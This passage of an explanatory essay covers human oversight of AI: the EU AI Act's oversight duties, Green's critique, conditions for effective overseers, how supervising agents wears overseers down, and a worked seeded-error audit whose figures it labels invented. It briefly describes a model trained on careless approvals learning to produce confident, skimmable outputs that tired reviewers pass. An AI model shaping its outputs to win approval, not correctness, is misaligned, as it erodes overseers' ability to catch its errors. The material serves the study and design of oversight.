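Where this works, the supervisor reads fewer outputs but has more responsibility for defining what counts as correct. Suppose an employee spends three minutes checking each of 1,000 replies a week, or 50 hours. If she overlooks a wrong date, one customer gets a false promise. She could instead spend ten hours writing a rule that checks the date in every reply, but if she types 60 instead of 30 in the rule, the software will approve the same mistake in all 1,000 replies.

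She should therefore test the rule before relying on it. She can try it on deliberately planted errors, or remove a condition to see what it was preventing, as Artificial Wasteland did with the Riemann hypothesis. Keeping the specification out of the model's control also helps. The Lean community put its statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code, so no change to those 17 million lines could alter the statement.

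## The EU's human oversight duty and what would satisfy it

No program can prove that an employer has interviewed the right job applicants, because people disagree about what makes someone right for a job. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, requires human oversight for many decisions like this. Suppliers of some systems must design them so that people can oversee them (Article 14), and organisations that use those systems must appoint suitable overseers (Article 26).

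### Which systems need an overseer

Both articles apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. Software for robot-assisted surgery is an example. They also include AI intended for uses listed in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, mentions sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit. The online shop's refund replies are not on the list, but the shop would be using a high-risk system if it used a model to screen applicants for warehouse jobs.

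The same language model could do both jobs, so its classification depends on the use its supplier intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating high-risk uses as intended if a supplier presents its system as suitable for nearly anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Banning CV screening in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes it. A general assistant therefore stays outside the duty only if its supplier clearly limits it to other uses wherever it describes the product. A customer that repurposes the assistant to screen applicants can take on the supplier's legal obligations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies not to treat "It is just a chatbot" as a legal analysis.

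Adding a reviewer doesn't change the classification either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines say that human involvement cannot change the supplier's intended purpose for a system. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* points out that a hospital could not avoid the rules by having a clinician check each result. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

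### What suppliers must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text. Suppliers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements. The supplier can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the customer to put in place, or do both. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

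- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

For the shop's screening tool, this might mean showing the relevant part of the CV beside each proposed rejection, letting a recruiter reverse the rejection, and adding a switch that sends all applications to people.

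Article 14's requirement on automation bias is weak, because a recruiter can know that people trust machines too much and still accept a wrong rejection. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the training manual. A regulator could reply that people who miss most of a system's errors are not overseeing it "effectively", but no court has yet had to decide how much that word requires.

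Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees the first one's answer is more likely to repeat any mistake in it.

EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match can lead to an arrest, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

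### What the organisation using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments kept this wording. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

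IAPP reports that companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart can show that a recruiter is assigned to oversee a hiring system, but not that she has time to read the CVs or that her manager would support her if she stopped the system.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is, how to do the job, or how to enforce it. She describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI, then hired them back as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors at least know the work they are supervising. Her complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the Act tasks national authorities with supervising compliance, but there is still little official detail on how to do the job well.

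### When the duty begins

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market when the rules begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A screening tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the duty for years. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, but this is debatable. For systems intended for public authorities, the Commission's draft guidelines give 2 August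 2030 as the final deadline.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets official European standards, so these will largely determine what suppliers do. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

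The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's version of it, includes clauses on testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers and cases where people cannot intervene in real time. Public comments closed on 7 October, according to DIN. If the testing clause stays in the final version, suppliers may have to measure automation bias instead of only warning about it. The Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements, and AESIA, Spain's AI agency, already offers a guide to Article 14.

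### Green's objection

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws like this can do harm. His 2021 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. The documents relied on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but rarely cited evidence that people can. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people cannot do so reliably.

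He argues that this makes oversight rules worse than useless. Suppose a court wants to use software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, and critics object that its predictions are inaccurate and biased. The court quiets the critics by promising that a judge will make every final decision, although nobody has fixed the software or shown that judges can spot its errors. When a bad prediction leads to a bad decision, the supplier and the court's managers can blame the judge.

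Green wrote before language models were in wide use, and later experiments have had more mixed results. Professional testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands from a coding agent, while people in Yan's experiment stopped roughly 60% of an agent's excessive actions. This wide range supports Green's narrower point that a legislature shouldn't assume oversight works without testing it, but it doesn't show that people can never oversee AI.

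The AI Act avoids part of his criticism. Many of the policies he studied allow an algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision. For example, Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if a person meaningfully reviews them. Under the AI Act, having a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the other requirements. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors, so the rest of his criticism still applies.

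Green would keep human oversight and allow some government algorithms. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency would publish this justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. It should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person overseeing it.

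Gathering this evidence would be expensive. If officials get 10% of benefit claims wrong and an agency hopes that an algorithm with a reviewer will reduce this to 8%, it would need about 3,200 decisions made each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to establish the right answer to every one. A national benefits agency could afford that, but a small town probably could not. The results would also go out of date if the supplier replaced the model. Green's public vote suits a government agency better than a private employer, because an employer has no electorate to approve its hiring software.

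### Authority to stop the system

A legal duty of oversight can be useful even before anyone has proved that overseers catch errors, because it gives someone authority. Suppose a recruiter notices that a screening tool rejects nearly everyone with a gap in their employment. Without the duty, she would have to persuade a manager who wants the vacancies filled quickly. Under Article 26, she must have the authority to oversee the tool, and her employer must suspend it once the employer has reason to think it presents a risk. The duty also lets applicants and regulators hold the employer responsible.

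The legal duty falls on the shop and not on the recruiter personally, whereas a lawyer who signs a court filing is personally liable for it. The recruiter should therefore be harder to turn into a moral crumple zone, though her employer can still blame her informally. McClune argues that organisations' current systems penalise the person who overrides the AI.

Giving a recruiter the power to stop the tool doesn't fully answer Green's objection. She won't use that power if she never notices the pattern, and the company can still advertise that she has it. But Green's alternative also needs someone with this power, because evidence that a system worked last year doesn't protect this year's applicants unless someone can switch it off. It would make sense to require both evidence before the system goes into use and a person with the power to stop it afterwards.

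### Four conditions for effective oversight

In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. She needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit her role. Comparing these with the Act shows where the law is thin:

| Condition | How a recruiter could lack it | Nearest requirement in the Act |
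|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Her override adds a note to the file, but the rejection goes out anyway | Ability to override and stop; authority |
| Access to knowledge | She sees a score but not the CV | Ability to understand and interpret; training |
| Self-control | She has doubts but is too tired to act on them | Awareness of automation bias; support |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to clear the queue before lunch | None directly |

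A supplier can give the overseer much of the necessary power and knowledge through good design. Self-control and intentions depend on the person, her workload and her employer, and they can change within a day, so an inspection before sale cannot guarantee them.

Mitchell and colleagues, who build on this work, add that the overseer should be rewarded for doing the job well. This matters because incentives shape intentions. A recruiter whose bonus depends on how many applications she processes has a reason not to look for mistakes, even if she took the job intending to do it well.

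### How supervising wears down the supervisor

Even an overseer who meets all four conditions may later stop meeting them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to the thinking that oversight requires, such as looking for evidence, considering other explanations and doubting a fluent answer. A recruiter who reads the model's summaries instead of CVs gets less practice at these.

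They also describe shortcuts that overseers develop. In one study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, which makes it harder to notice when they fail.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for shortcuts. Much of it comes from self-reports and from students, and the cited study of brain activity is about essay writing. The drop in doctors' unaided performance after Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI fits the argument better, but those doctors were using AI to find growths, not supervising an agent. Overseers probably lose some skill, but nobody has established how fast an agent's overseer loses it or how much practice would prevent it.

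Careless approvals can also damage the model, even if the developer doesn't intend it. If the developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. People are then less likely to check the outputs carefully, so the next round of approvals is worse.

Suppose a model is trained on the outputs its overseer approves. It makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and she rejects no correct ones. If she catches 80% of the errors, she approves 920 outputs, of which 20 (2.2%) are wrong. If she catches only 30%, she approves 970, of which 70 (7.2%) are wrong, so the share of bad examples in the training data more than triples. Scattered mistakes might do little harm, since they would push the model in different directions. But if the mistakes share a feature, such as a persuasive tone,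 the model would learn to repeat it.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but do not measure it in a deployed agent. Still, people hired to judge AI output sometimes stop judging it themselves. McClune cites a September report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who help train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do their work.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collect about 20 remedies for developers and for organisations that use agents. One is to have the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's, which should reduce anchoring and leaves a record to compare later. In the trial with heart sounds, judging first did not help doctors notice a failing AI, so an organisation should test this remedy before relying on it. A related idea is to let the overseer decide whether to see the AI's answer.

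In batch review, an agent finishes a coherent piece of work and shows all the changes together instead of asking for permission at every step. A recruiter who sees 40 proposed rejections side by side may notice that 30 of them have employment gaps, a pattern she could easily miss if they arrived one at a time. But a batch is safe only if nothing in it takes effect before she has reviewed it, and a very large batch may get no more attention than a long queue.

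Other remedies change how the recruiter's working day is organized. Breaks and shifts limit fatigue, which matters because testers' vigilance fell considerably over a single session. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. For example, the recruiter might read CVs unaided every Friday. This should preserve her skill and give the shop decisions to compare with the model's, but it gives up a fifth of the time the tool was supposed to save.

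Separating roles means that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval. At the shop, the manager who needs 20 packers by Monday shouldn't check the tool's choices. Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to remove volume targets and reward careful scrutiny. But an independent overseer may know less about the job, so she needs access to people who know it well.

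Several of the remedies involve monitoring the overseer. If her approvals get faster while the work gets more complex, or if she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, she may no longer be paying attention. Deliberately planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, test her attention directly. If she misses them, the organisation can respond with a break, a rotation or more training. It can also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that the file is missing.

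Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to discipline people. Goodhart's law also applies, meaning that a measure becomes less useful once people try to improve their score on it. A recruiter who loses pay for missed seeded errors may learn to recognise the planted applications instead of reading the real ones more carefully.

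*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiments. It takes most of the remedies from research on other kinds of automation, and its source for rotation is a 1996 study of how people monitor automated systems. It ends by calling for others to evaluate such measures.

The experiments by Anthropic and Yan did involve people supervising agents, but they compared human approval with automated checks and, in Yan's case, with rules set in advance. They do not show whether rotation, breaks or separate roles improve the oversight of agents.

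### Objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the problem will fade as users get used to agents, the way they got used to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The second argument is too pessimistic, since developers on GitHub soon learned to check agents' changes more often, though that doesn't show that they check well.

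Others think better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that few people read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift. This is a good argument against tools that only give the overseer more to read, but it applies less to tools that block an action automatically, because those keep working when the overseer is tired.

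A third objection is that well-trained models will eventually need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that models trained on human preferences would inherit those of careless overseers. Developers could use people's approvals more safely if they checked those approvals against an independent measure of quality.

### A worked audit

A seeded-error audit provides such a measure and the kind of evidence Green wants. No official text describes the audit below, and its figures are invented, but an organisation could run it with ordinary records.

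Suppose the shop has grown into a large retailer that receives 2,000 job applications a month. A model labels each applicant as meeting the requirements or not, and recruiters review every label. The auditor first needs to know how often the model is wrong. A separate panel, which doesn't see the model's labels, examines 500 applications at the start and another 500 five months later. Each time, it disagrees with 40 of the labels, so the auditor estimates the error rate, e, at 8%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 11%. At ten minutes per application, the panel spends about 167 hours on the two samples.

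The auditor also seeds 100 errors over the five months, 20 a month. Each is an invented application with a wrong label, modelled on a mistake the tool has made. If the auditor seeded only obvious mistakes, the catch rate would be too high. The recruiters know that an audit is under way but not which applications are invented, and no real applicant loses an interview because of the seeded errors. The auditor also records the override rate, the share of real applications on which a recruiter changed the label.

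| Month | Seeded errors caught | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 20 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 15 of 20 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 12 of 20 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 10 of 20 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 7 of 20 | 3.7% |

The recruiters caught 60 of the 100 errors overall, but their detection rate fell over time. Twenty errors a month are too few to judge any single month, so the auditor compares the first two months (31 of 40, or 78%) with the last two (17 of 40, or 43%). The rate fell by 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 55, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

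The override rate alone would be ambiguous. With c for the catch rate and s for the share of correct labels spoiled, as in the formula for residual error, the override rate o is

o = ec + (1 − e)s

In the fifth month, recruiters changed 3.7% of the labels, although about 8% were wrong. Even if every change was right, they caught only about 46% of the errors (3.7 ÷ 8), or 62% if the true error rate was 6%. An override rate of 8% wouldn't have proved they were doing well, since they might have changed correct labels.

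A falling override rate could also mean that the model had improved. If only 3% of its labels were wrong, and recruiters still caught 80% of the errors and wrongly overrode 1% of the correct labels, they would have overridden about 3.4% of all labels, close to the real figure for the fifth month. The auditor can rule this out because the second panel found as many errors as the first, and because the recruiters were also missing more of the seeded errors.

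Rearranging the formula gives an s of about 1% in both the first month and the last. The auditor can now estimate how many wrong labels remained after review. In the first month there were about 50 among 2,000 applications, 32 that recruiters missed and 18 that they introduced. In the fifth month there were about 122. Without review there would have been 160, so the recruiters were still helping, but much less than before.

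The retailer should decide before the audit what result would make it act. If it will accept at most 80 uncaught wrong labels a month, recruiters have to catch about 62% of the errors. They caught 55% in the third and fourth months together, so the retailer should have stepped in by then. It could suspend the tool, and Article 26 may require it to if the errors put applicants' rights at risk. If it keeps logs for six months, it can find the people the tool has wrongly rejected since the audit began.

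If the retailer keeps the tool, it could also test whether regularly rotating recruiters off it helps them catch more errors. It could randomly assign half the recruiters to read applications unaided every Friday and plant 100 new errors in each group's work. If rotation raised the catch rate from 43% to 63%, an audit of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The audit would probably not detect a gain of ten points, so the retailer would need to plant more errors or run it for longer before concluding that rotation wasn't worth a fifth of its recruiters' time.
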